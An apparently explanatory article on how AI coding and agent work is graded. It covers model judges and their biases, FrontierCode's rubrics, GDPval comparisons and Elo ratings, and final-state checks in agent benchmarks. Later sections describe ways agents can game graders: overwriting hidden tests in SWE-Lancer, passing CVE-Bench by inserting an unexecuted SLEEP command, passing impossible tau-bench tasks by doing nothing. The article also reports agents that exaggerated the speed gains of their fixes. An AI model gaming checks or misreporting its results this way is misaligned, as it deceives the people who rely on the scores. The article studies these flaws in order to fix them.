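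Length bias is a preference for longer answers, which can look more thorough. It could lead a judge to reward the input checks that GPT-5.4 added to a one-line repair, even though the developers in Zhu and colleagues' study generally favoured smaller edits. Length bias could also apply to the descriptions that accompany code. In Qi and colleagues' data, Codex described its fixes in about 40 words and Copilot, GitHub's agent, in nearly 400. Projects merged 73% of the Codex fixes and 50% of the Copilot fixes, but merged and rejected fixes from the same agent had descriptions of about the same length. A judge influenced by description length would therefore mostly be responding to each agent's template.

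A judge may also favour work by its own model or a closely related one, perhaps because the code resembles what it would have written, and this can distort a ranking. Suppose two models, one of them related to the judge, each produce 50 good patches out of 100, and the judge passes all the good ones. If it also passes 30% of the related model's bad patches and 20% of the other model's, their scores are 65 and 60, although the models are equally good.

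A study's design can limit the effect of a judge's preference for familiar work. Both fixes in each of Qi and colleagues' pairs came from the same agent, so a preference for one agent's work couldn't decide the choice. Lu and colleagues used a DeepSeek judge for models from three other companies. Shi and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge patches from a Google repair agent, with no patches from other companies for comparison, so their study can't show whether the judge favoured familiar work.

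### Judges checked on real patches

The three judges had different inputs and different standards to meet.

| | Shi and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Input | Bug report, patch, rubric | Titles, descriptions, file lists and diff excerpts of two fixes | Task statement, patch, rubric |
| Question | Valid or invalid? | Which would you merge? | Scores on three qualities |
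| Human standard | Consensus of three raters | The project's merge decision | Engineers' review of the rubrics, not of the scores |
| Sample | 115 patches | 40 pairs | 28 tasks |
| Agreement | 78%, kappa 0.57 | 33 of 40 pairs (82.5%) | No rate for verdicts |

The Gemini judge was too lenient, passing 63 of the 115 patches while the human panel accepted 44. The panel considered the scope and design of a fix as well as whether it worked, and by that standard 22 of the judge's 25 errors were false positives. The panel agreed with 49 of the judge's 52 rejections but only 41 of its 63 approvals, so the judge is useful for discarding bad patches before a human review but much less useful for deciding what to merge.

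The judge's errors resembled the raters' disputes. In 10 cases it missed a requirement in the rubric, in 9 its verdict differed from the panel's over unnecessary changes, and in 6 the rubric was unclear. Shi and colleagues suggest treating any patch with unnecessary changes as invalid, which would make the verdicts more consistent by taking one side in the dispute over such changes.

The Claude Opus judge chose the merged fix in 33 of the 40 pairs (82.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 91%), much better than any of the metrics. A simple preference for shorter or longer fixes can't explain this, since always choosing the smaller fix would have been right in 23 pairs and always choosing the larger one in at most 17. The judge was also right in 12 of the 16 pairs where the deleted-line share pointed to the unmerged fix.

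The judge's reasons mostly concerned unnecessary machinery, readability and exaggerated claims. In one pair of fixes to a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim, the merged fix changed 13 lines so that an update ran only when an overlay was visible. The rejected fix added 123 lines and deleted 40 across ten files to store pointers to the game's data. The judge's reasons against it were that the stored pointers could become outdated and that nobody had measured the claimed savings. The project's reviewer had also asked what the caching saved in practice, and Copilot had written that the gains were much smaller than its description claimed.

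Merge decisions are a questionable standard, though. Of the 306 fixes that people merged from their own agents, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those had no written comment from a human. Whether a project accepted a fix also depended heavily on how often it had merged agent pull requests before. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Drawing both fixes from the same repository removes much of that influence, but it doesn't ensure that each fix was carefully reviewed.

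A merged fix may not work. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged fixes and found that 18 delivered the improvement, 3 delivered less than claimed, and 9 gave no significant gain or made things slower. They also describe a fix to an audio library that was meant to save the results of a calculation for reuse. It never stored the data it needed for comparison, so the program repeated the calculation every time. The owner merged it after four minutes. If merging is the standard, a judge that rejected the fix for this mistake would be counted as wrong. The 33 out of 40 is therefore good evidence that a model can recognise what projects tend to merge, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise good code.

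Lu and colleagues had four engineers review the rubrics for tasks built from code the engineers had written themselves. The engineers approved 97.0% of the criteria for clarity, 99.1% for design and 99.6% for repository fit. These approval rates don't measure how often the engineers would have given the same verdict as the judge, because people can agree on what to look for in a patch and still disagree about whether the patch has it.

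This judge may be lenient. It rejected only 50 (2.1%) of the 2,423 CropChat attempts that passed the hidden tests, while METR's maintainers refused roughly 60% of passing patches before adjustment. The comparison is loose because the projects and models differ and METR's figure includes patches that didn't work. Still, some of the difference must come from the judge's rubrics, which deliberately leave out test coverage, robustness beyond the stated requirements, and unrelated changes bundled into a patch. A maintainer might refuse a patch for any of those.

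The judge rejected a larger share of passing attempts, 13 of 103 (12.6%), on a second benchmark, which Lu and colleagues built from one company's large codebase. They attribute the higher rate to the stricter architecture and conventions of a mature codebase.

Lu and colleagues also ran the judge on the reference patches before admitting any task, and dropped the 34 of 309 tasks whose patches it rejected. This check removes rubrics that are too harsh, along with some badly written reference patches, but it can't detect leniency, because a judge that approved everything would also pass.

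The judge rejects some patches for minor faults. One patch for a homepage redesign passed its tests but put closing brackets on a new line, contrary to the project's formatting settings. In all three runs, the judge gave it a 0 for repository fit, a score meant for defects that block a merge. The convention is real, but a formatting tool could have fixed the brackets automatically, and many maintainers would just run one.

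### What test results and a reference patch add

A judge that only reads a patch has to predict what the program will do. Test results show some of this directly. Shi and colleagues found five patches that the Gemini judge had rejected for supposed compilation errors, although all five had compiled and passed the test for the bug. The rubric required an extra dependency that these patches didn't need. Including the test results in the prompt might have prevented the mistake.

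Running the code is even more important for checking claims about speed. One agent said that its rewrite of a function for removing duplicate file paths made it 2 to 7 times faster. When Qi and colleagues ran it on 1,000 paths, it took two and a half times as long as the original. A reviewer could find the new code sensible and not notice that it was slower. But passing tests doesn't establish that code is good, since all 71 patches that the human panel at Google rejected had passed their tests.

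A reference patch shows the judge where the fault lies and what one correct solution looks like, which makes it easier to notice a patch that only hides the symptom. But the judge may treat incidental choices in the reference as requirements, like the particular C++ feature in the Google rubric, and reject other correct solutions.

Shi and colleagues tested several ways of giving the judge this information. For each bug, Gemini drafted a rubric from the bug report and the human fix, and engineers then edited the rubric. The error counts below are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

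| Added to the bug report and patch | Kappa with the panel | Invalid patches passed (of 71) | Valid patches rejected (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited rubric | 0.57 | 22 | 3 |
| Unedited rubric | 0.38 | 19 | 15 |
| Reference patch alone | 0.39 | 29 | 7 |

The unedited rubrics rejected about a third of the valid patches. Engineers changed 44 of the 50 draft rubrics, mostly by deleting things. In 31 drafts they removed unnecessary demands, such as a rule that changes must be minimal, and in 10 they loosened requirements that followed the human fix too closely. After the edits, wrong rejections fell from 15 to 3.

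Editing didn't make the judge better at catching invalid patches, and the number it passed rose from 19 to 22. The paper correctly reports that precision improved from 0.60 to 0.65, but the gain came from the judge approving more valid patches.

When the judge had only the reference patch, it was too lenient more often than too strict, so showing a judge one solution doesn't always make it reject the others. Such rejections were a bigger problem in this study when the model had turned the solution into a list of written requirements. The panel also used the edited rubrics, which probably increased its agreement with the judge that received them.

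### Using a judge to check the tests

A strong model can also serve as the standard for checking hidden tests, as in Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve reported that the tests in its own benchmark, DeepSWE, accepted wrong patches 0.3% of the time.

Lu and colleagues followed the same general procedure with GPT-6 Astra as the judge. They had GPT-5.6 Terra make 150 attempts on each benchmark, across 50 tasks. The counts are calculated from their percentages.

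| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed the tests | 82 | 39 |
| Passed, but wrong according to the judge | 28 | 26 |
| Failed, but correct according to the judge | 26 | 5 |

Astra labelled two thirds of the passing patches on DeepSWE as wrong, which is 17.3% of all attempts. Datacurve reported 0.3%, and changing the denominator would not close the gap. It's hard to see how such a large difference could arise only because the two audits used different attempts and each team was introducing its own benchmark. Either DeepSWE's tests are much looser than Datacurve reported, or Astra labelled many working patches as wrong. Both audits relied on a model's labels, so engineers would need to examine the 26 disputed patches to find out which is right.

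## Rubrics and comparisons for work with no single right answer

A model judge needs a standard of good work, so many benchmark developers have an expert write a rubric for each task before any agent attempts it. A program or a model then checks every submission against the rubric. Rubrics suit work that tests can't fully grade, such as a tax return or the design of a patch. The alternative is to compare two pieces of work and choose the better one, which requires no written criteria.

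### How a maintainer's judgement becomes a FrontierCode score

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode in June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks using code from 36 repositories. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that each task took over 40 hours, which comes to at least 6,000 hours in total. At ten minutes per patch, a maintainer could review 36,000 patches in that time, enough for five attempts at every task by 48 models. Writing rubrics for a benchmark therefore saves expert time only if it is used to test many models.

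The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's guidelines on testing and style, and has to infer everything else from the code. The grader combines several kinds of check.

| What it examines | How it works | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs hidden tests | All of them pass |
| Existing behaviour, build and style | Runs the project's own commands | The commands report no error |
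| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the old code | They fail |
| Behaviour, where good solutions vary a lot | A model adapts the tests or the code to each other, then the tests run | The adapted tests pass |
| Scope | Compares the changes with limits on files, size and location | The changes stay within the limits |
| Code quality | A model judge reads the changes with a written criterion | The judge's score reaches a threshold |

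The agent's tests have to fail on the old code because a test that passes both before and after a fix is no evidence that the fix works. But a test that calls a newly added function will meet this condition even if it never checks what the function returns, because the function doesn't exist in the old code.

Code metrics usually lack a pass mark, but the scope check provides one by letting a maintainer set a limit for a particular task. If the limit is too tight, it will reject sound solutions the maintainer didn't think of.

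One way to handle overly strict tests is to adapt them to each patch. In the pylint task described earlier, for example, a model could replace `get_annotation` in the hidden tests with the patch's name for its helper function, then run the tests as usual. But the model might also change what the tests require and turn a real failure into a pass. Lu, Pan and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

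Each criterion is either blocking or non-blocking. Blocking criteria cover anything that would stop a maintainer from merging the patch, such as wrong behaviour or edits outside the task's scope. Non-blocking criteria cover qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other patch passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

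Here is an invented rubric with three blocking and two non-blocking criteria, each worth 20 points:

| Patch | Blocking criteria met | Non-blocking criteria met | Points before the rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 100 | 100 |

If an agent's five attempts produced patch A twice, B twice and C once, its average score would be 44% and its pass rate 60%. The average score is the headline figure, but the pass rate is closer to the share of patches a maintainer would merge. Since no patch scores more than 100%, the pass rate is always at least as high as the average score.

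### A patch that works and scores zero

One task comes from jsonschema, a project written in C++. The agent has to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints a message to the standard error stream with the prefix "warning:", and then use it for all the warnings in the code. Some of these warnings run over several lines. A blocking criterion requires the whole message to go through the new function, as in this simplified version:

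```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the equivalent of this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

The two versions print the same text in the same place, so testing the output cannot distinguish them. The second version relies on `LOG_WARNING` writing to `std::cerr`, the standard error stream. If a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line of each warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen.

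That is a good reason to prefer the first version, but it may not justify a score of zero. A reviewer could point out the problem in one comment, and the contributor could fix it in minutes. METR's maintainers could record that a patch was nearly mergeable, while FrontierCode gives this patch the same score as one that doesn't compile.

Whether the agent should have known is also debatable. Under the task description, it had to encapsulate all warning logs, which arguably includes the later lines. But it also had to use the function for every message of the form "warning: <message>", and Claude Opus 4.8 did that literally. Rejecting the patch is a false negative if the standard is functional correctness, but a correct rejection if the standard is mergeability and the maintainer really would have refused the patch.

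### Trying to break the rubric

Each task's author checks whether the rubric is too loose or too strict. To find loose criteria, the author acts as a lazy or adversarial programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. Devin also looks for loopholes. To find overly strict criteria, the author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes.

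The task's author also writes four solutions of different quality, intended to score between 0 and 100%, to check that the rubric separates them. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the task. Researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

This is far more testing than SWE-bench's hidden tests received. Its main weakness is that the person who writes the rubric also writes most of the solutions that test it. An author who didn't think of a fault when writing the criteria may not think of it when trying to cheat the rubric either. Having Devin and outside reviewers try as well should help, but it's hard to say how much without labels from people who had no part in the task.

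### The claim of 81% fewer errors

Cognition advertises a large improvement in accuracy but describes it in two ways. At the start of their post, Lu, Pan and colleagues claim an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Later they claim 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", and they define these errors to include false negatives.

The difference matters because a grader can eliminate false positives by rejecting everything. Cutting Datacurve's 8.5% estimate for SWE-Bench Pro by 81%, for instance, would leave about 1.6%. That would be excellent, but it wouldn't measure how many good patches FrontierCode rejects. Wrong rejections are the more obvious worry with strict criteria like the one for `LOG_WARNING`.

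Lu, Pan and colleagues define both kinds of error by whether a solution is correct, not by whether a maintainer would merge it. By that definition, the `LOG_WARNING` patch should count as a false negative, because it behaves exactly as the task requires. They may have used a broader sense of "correct" when they counted the errors. They say the figure comes from an analysis of agent trajectories but don't explain who decided which solutions were wrong.

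They also conclude that FrontierCode gives the most accurate ranking available. But a low error rate doesn't guarantee the most accurate ranking if the remaining errors favour some models.

The most useful evidence would be independent verdicts from maintainers on the patches that FrontierCode scored, but Lu, Pan and colleagues report none. They write that the maintainers would approve any pull request that meets the criteria. The maintainers already work with Cognition, so the company could test this by showing them a few hundred of the agents' patches, without the scores, and asking which ones they would merge.

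Outsiders can't easily run this check because Cognition keeps the tasks private. Cognition has good reason to keep them out of models' training data, but readers have to trust that most of the rubrics are good. Cognition also has a commercial interest, because it sells an agent for the kind of work the benchmark measures. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page that tracks results on an updated version, labels the benchmark "Not enough info" and takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard.

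Artificial Analysis runs an implementation of FrontierCode's second version, with 132 tasks, which it lists among its other evaluations on its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page. An outside run can confirm a model's score, but it uses the same benchmark, so it can't confirm that the score matches a maintainer's opinion.

### FrontierCode's scores so far

The June results depended heavily on the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100, and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These sets are nested, so the scores on the other two groups of 50 follow by subtraction:

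- middle 50 tasks: (100 × 34.3 − 50 × 13.4) / 50 ≈ 55%
- easiest 50 tasks: (150 × 51.8 − 100 × 34.3) / 50 ≈ 87%

If the model did best at the same reasoning effort on all three sets, its headline score could be reported as either 13% or 52% in the same week.

In October 2026 Cognition released a harder version of FrontierCode. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for eight models on both versions, with each model at its best reasoning effort.

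| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

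The top two models kept their places, but SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. Cognition changed several things at once, so the table doesn't show why. The new tasks come from more repositories, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. The tasks also have 43% more blocking criteria, many of which require thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the prompt doesn't mention.

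Extra blocking criteria lower scores even if each is no harder than the old ones, and they hurt weaker models more. Suppose a strong model meets each blocking criterion 95% of the time and a weaker one 90% of the time, independently. Going from 7 blocking criteria to 10, an increase of 43%, changes their pass rates as follows:

- strong model: 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% falls to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%
- weaker model: 0.90⁷ ≈ 48% falls to 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 35%

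Cognition presents the wider spread between models as an advantage of the new version. The wider spread does make the models easier to rank, but some of it probably comes from this arithmetic and would appear even if maintainers didn't care about the new criteria.

### Faults that nobody listed

A rubric covers only the faults its author foresaw and any others that a broadly worded criterion catches, whereas a maintainer reading a patch can object to something they have never seen before.

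Even good reviewers miss things when they prepare a task. Cognition found many subtle problems in the human solutions it took from real projects, and in 80% of the new tasks the reference solution now differs from the code the project merged. In one case an agent found a security vulnerability in the original code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. A rubric based on the original solution would presumably have had no criterion covering that vulnerability.

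Legal work has a similar problem with invented facts, because a false citation can appear anywhere in a document and no rubric can list every possible one. Harvey LAB-AA, an evaluation with 120 private legal tasks, uses three model judges to grade each document criterion by criterion. Its current version also compares the whole document with the source files. According to Artificial Analysis, a document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This check can catch invented facts that no criterion lists, but only if the judges notice them.

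Rubrics also handle trade-offs badly. A maintainer might accept a long patch because it removes a duplicated function, and refuse an equally long patch that removes nothing. A size limit treats both patches the same, and adding up points doesn't help, because the importance of one criterion depends on how the patch does on another. The rubric writer could add a rule for this case, but would have to anticipate it first.

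### Weights and thresholds

Someone also has to decide how much each criterion counts. Suppose two reports get these marks out of 10:

| | Accuracy | Presentation | Total at 70:30 | Total at 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Report B | 7 | 9 | 7.6 | 7.8 |

Lowering the weight on accuracy from 70% to 60% changes the winner from Report A to Report B. Few experts could defend one of these weightings over the other, and two experts who agree on every mark could still disagree about which report is better.

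The rule for combining criteria can matter even more than the weights. An agent that meets each of 20 equally weighted criteria 95% of the time, independently of the others, has an average mark of 95%. But it meets at least 19 of the criteria in about 74% of its attempts, and all 20 in only 36%. A company could publish any of these three figures as the agent's score.

Published scores use several of these rules. On GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, an answer must meet every criterion to pass, and Artificial Analysis shows one by Gemini 3.5 Flash that met 90.9% of them and failed. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* also requires every criterion, and reports that the best models pass about 30% of its 124 questions about how large codebases work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* sets the threshold at 95% for 50 professional tax assignments, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes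 10.8% of attempts. A model can score low under such rules even if most of its work is right. A strict rule can still be closer to an expert's verdict than an average would be, because a tax return with one serious error may be useless to the client.

In PaperBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, agents try to replicate the results of 20 machine-learning papers. OpenAI developed the rubrics with the papers' authors, and they contain 8,316 criteria in total. Each rubric is a weighted tree that divides the replication into smaller and smaller parts, until each can be graded yes or no. The score of a larger part is the weighted average of the scores of the parts directly below it.

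Suppose a small tree has two branches: the method, with a weight of 3, and the experiments, with a weight of 1. The agent meets one of two criteria for the method and one of four for the experiments. Its score is

(3 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4) / 4 ≈ 44%

A simple count would give 2 out of 6, or 33%. Each method criterion is worth 37.5% of the total and each experiment criterion about 6%, so how much a criterion counts depends largely on how the author first divided the task.

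OpenAI also tested the model judge that applies these rubrics by comparing its verdicts with those of people who graded some replication attempts criterion by criterion. A judge based on o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were right with the share of true passes it found. Mistakes on single criteria do less damage here than in FrontierCode, where one mistaken fail on a blocking criterion changes the whole score to zero. Here, the score is an average over hundreds of criteria, so some mistakes cancel out. The best agent at launch, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%, but that model is now far out of date.

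### GDPval and the expert's choice between two files

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses experts' preferences between two pieces of work as its main measure, rather than written criteria. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. The finished work consists of files such as spreadsheets, slides and design drawings, and a typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

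For a public subset of 220 tasks, an expert in the relevant occupation reads the request and ranks unlabelled files from a model and a human professional. The main result is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest share of the models in the 2025 paper, at 47.6%.

An expert making this choice can react to faults that no rubric author would have listed. For example, more than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, which people notice immediately but a rubric about the content of a financial report would probably not mention. When the researchers added a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files carefully, partly by viewing them as images, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

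Comparisons leave each expert to decide how much weight to give each quality. GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy and Claude Opus 4.1 on appearance, so their ranking partly reflects how much the experts valued accuracy relative to appearance. Comparisons also don't show whether either piece of work is good enough to use.

The experts' grading was not fully blind. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content unchanged, and Grok's output occasionally included the name "Grok". OpenAI's models often used em dashes, which an attentive grader could have learned to recognise.

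The biggest drawback is the expert time required. Each model made three attempts at each of the 220 tasks, and three experts graded every attempt, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model required about 2,000 hours of professional work.

OpenAI therefore trained a model to imitate the experts' choices. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5% below the experts, meaning percentage points. The gap looks larger when measured against chance agreement, which would be about 50% if wins and losses were equally common and ties were rare. The experts would then be 21 points above chance and the model 16, about a quarter less.

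Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute. Because of its limitations, they don't provide automated results for all 220 tasks. A single comparison is weak evidence even when an expert makes it.

### What changes when models replace the experts

Artificial Analysis's adaptation of GDPval, GDPval-AA, uses the 220 public tasks but replaces the expert graders with models and changes what each output is compared against.

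| | GDPval | GDPval-AA v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Experts in the occupation | A panel of model judges |
| What the model's work competes with | A human professional's work | Other models' work |
| Result | Share of wins and ties | Elo rating |

An Elo rating, which originated in chess, turns many pairwise results into one scale. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the scale gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a fixed rating of 1600. Under the standard formula, a model with rating *R*₁ should beat one with rating *R*₂ with probability

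1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating, 1866, which corresponds to an 82% chance of beating DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) are about 10 points behind, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of comparisons. The intervals around all three ratings are about 26 points either way, so there is no clear winner among them.

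These numbers don't show how the models compare with people. The 266-point gap between a rating of 1866 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating would be the same whether a human professional rated far above or far below 1866. An unofficial wiki, systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, reports that the previous version anchored the scale to human work, which would have made this comparison easier. Ratings are also hard to compare over time because Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the scale in September to keep ratings more stable as new models arrive.

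A bias that the judges share could move a rating by more than its confidence interval. Suppose experts would split evenly between two models' work, but the judges favor the first model's formatting and give that model one in ten of the comparisons it should have lost. It then wins 55% of the time, which puts it 35 points ahead. More comparisons would narrow the interval but leave the bias in place. Only expert labels on a sample of the same pairs could reveal it.

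OpenAI's 66% can't be used to answer this question for GDPval-AA, because it comes from a different judge comparing different work. Comparing the two leaderboards wouldn't isolate the effect of replacing the experts either, because Artificial Analysis also gave the models its own agent harness and had them compete with one another.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, uses human graders to judge agents' work on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The graders compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so this figure is useful mainly for comparison with other results from the same time.

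Only weeks earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 had matched or beaten professionals on 47.6% of comparisons in GDPval. In both benchmarks, people graded the output against a professional's work, so automated grading can't explain the difference. Much of it probably comes from the tasks. GDPval's prompts supply the full context, and Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that depends on proprietary software or on communication with other people.

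## Grading agents that act: end states and records of steps

Many agents rebook flights, edit calendars and fill in web forms, leaving a changed database or device rather than a patch or a report. An automated grader can inspect this end state after the agent stops. It can also examine the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and observations. In practice, a model judge does this.

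### What a final-state check compares

A benchmark's designers store the result they expect, and a program compares it with the state the agent left. These programs differ in how much of the environment they check.

- In tau-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The program compares the company's database after the conversation with the expected database. For some tasks it also searches the agent's replies for a required piece of text, such as a number.
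- In WebArena, an agent works on self-hosted websites, including a shop and a forum. If the user asked a question, the program compares the agent's answer with a stored one. If the user wanted something changed, it looks up the part of the site that should now be different.
- In OSWorld, an agent operates a desktop computer, and the program inspects the files, settings or web pages that matter for the task.
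- Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, test assistants that have to act on photos and screenshots. Their program takes a snapshot of the simulated apps before and after the task, and compares the difference with a list of expected changes, such as new items in a shopping cart.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist appointment from Tuesday to Friday. A narrow check tests only whether the appointment was moved correctly, while a broad one also tests whether anything else in the calendar changed.

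| What the agent did | Narrow check | Broad check |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the appointment | Pass | Pass |
| Moved it and deleted Friday's lunch to make room | Pass | Fail |
| Moved it and added a note with the old date | Pass | Fail |
| Nothing | Fail | Fail |

An expert would object to the deleted lunch, which the narrow check misses, but probably wouldn't mind the note, which the broad check counts as a failure.

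### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, surveyed 17 popular agent benchmarks and turned the problems they found into a checklist. The checklist covers how well a benchmark reports its own limits and whether it meets two conditions for a meaningful score. The first, task validity, means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. The second, outcome validity, means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded.

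For final-state checks, the checklist has three requirements:

- The expected result covers every end state that a successful agent could reach.
- The comparison includes things that should have stayed the same.
- The expected result is complex enough that a trivial or random change won't produce it.

The researchers applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They then measured how much some of the flaws mattered, and did the same for CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web software.

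| Benchmark | Flaw | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| tau-bench, airline tasks | Reciting the whole database also satisfies the text searches | A reciting agent scores 40% |
| WebArena | Text searches ignore irrelevant additions, and a model judge accepts some wrong or empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
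| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Live websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the hidden tests | 100% is possible without solving a task |
| CVE-Bench | The check looks for an attack command without confirming that it ran | 32.5 points too high |

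The tau-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show what a useless or dishonest agent could score, and ordinary agents' scores may be much closer to the truth. The OSWorld and KernelBench figures estimate how far off the scores of real systems were. All of these figures describe the benchmarks as they stood by mid-2025, so a reader of a newer score should check which version produced it.

### When doing nothing passes

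In tau-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, finds the rule and refuses, so the database should end up unchanged. But an agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. That agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024.

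The do-nothing agent looks even better on pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. An ordinary agent's score falls as *k* rises because it is not fully reliable, while the do-nothing agent's score stays at 38%.

Real agents don't collect these points automatically, since an agent that wrongly grants the refund fails the task. The trouble is that the total mixes two abilities. Imagine 100 airline tasks, 38 of them impossible, and two agents that both score 50%:

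| | Impossible tasks passed | Possible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 38 of 38 | 12 of 62 (19%) |
| Agent B | 19 of 38 | 31 of 62 (50%) |

Agent A rarely gets anything done, and Agent B grants half of the requests it should refuse. An airline would want to know which of these it was buying, and it could tell from separate scores for requests that should be granted and requests that should be refused. Separate scores wouldn't fix how empty replies are graded, though. A customer service expert would reject an empty reply because the customer still doesn't know whether the refund is coming, and a grader has to read the conversation to catch that.

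Running a do-nothing agent on a benchmark takes very little effort. Yet of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed in detail, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, included results for any trivial agent.

### Good results that fail and bad ones that pass

Final-state checks also fail good work when it takes an unexpected form. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WebArena in which a user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park, but the program failed it because the reply had to be exactly "Acadia National Park".

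Sometimes the designers haven't thought of every acceptable result. The airline loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found, described earlier, is one example. Another is in BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, where one task is to find details of the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns only one. Both answer the question, but their results differ, and BIRD grades by comparing results.

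In OSWorld, good work failed because websites had changed. Some of the benchmark's checks look for particular elements on live web pages, and redesigns had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. The checklist paper says that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 percentage points. But 13 is 28% of 46, so the drop would be that large only if UI-TARS would otherwise have passed all 13 broken tasks. It is safer to read the figure as the most that the broken tasks could have lowered any agent's score on the Chrome tasks.

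Checks of the end state can also miss harmful side effects. According to the checklist assessments, WebArena and OSWorld inspect only what is relevant to the task, so an agent could do damage elsewhere and still pass. The broader comparison in tau-bench would detect an extra cancelled booking, but even a complete database comparison misses harm that leaves no trace in the database, such as telling a customer something false about their rights.

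An agent can also pass a check by producing a sign of success without succeeding. One kind of attack in CVE-Bench extracts secrets from a database by making it pause whenever a guess is right, then timing the response. The grading program searched the database's log for the pause command, `SLEEP`, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even where the database never executed it. In another kind of attack, the agent was supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server, but it could pass by contacting that server directly.

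Zhu and colleagues repaired both checks. They noticed the server problem because agents kept passing in trial runs, and closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. Cybersecurity experts confirmed that the revision removed about 33 points of overestimation. Such flaws can be fixed, but in this case someone first had to examine suspicious passes.

### What a trajectory judge receives

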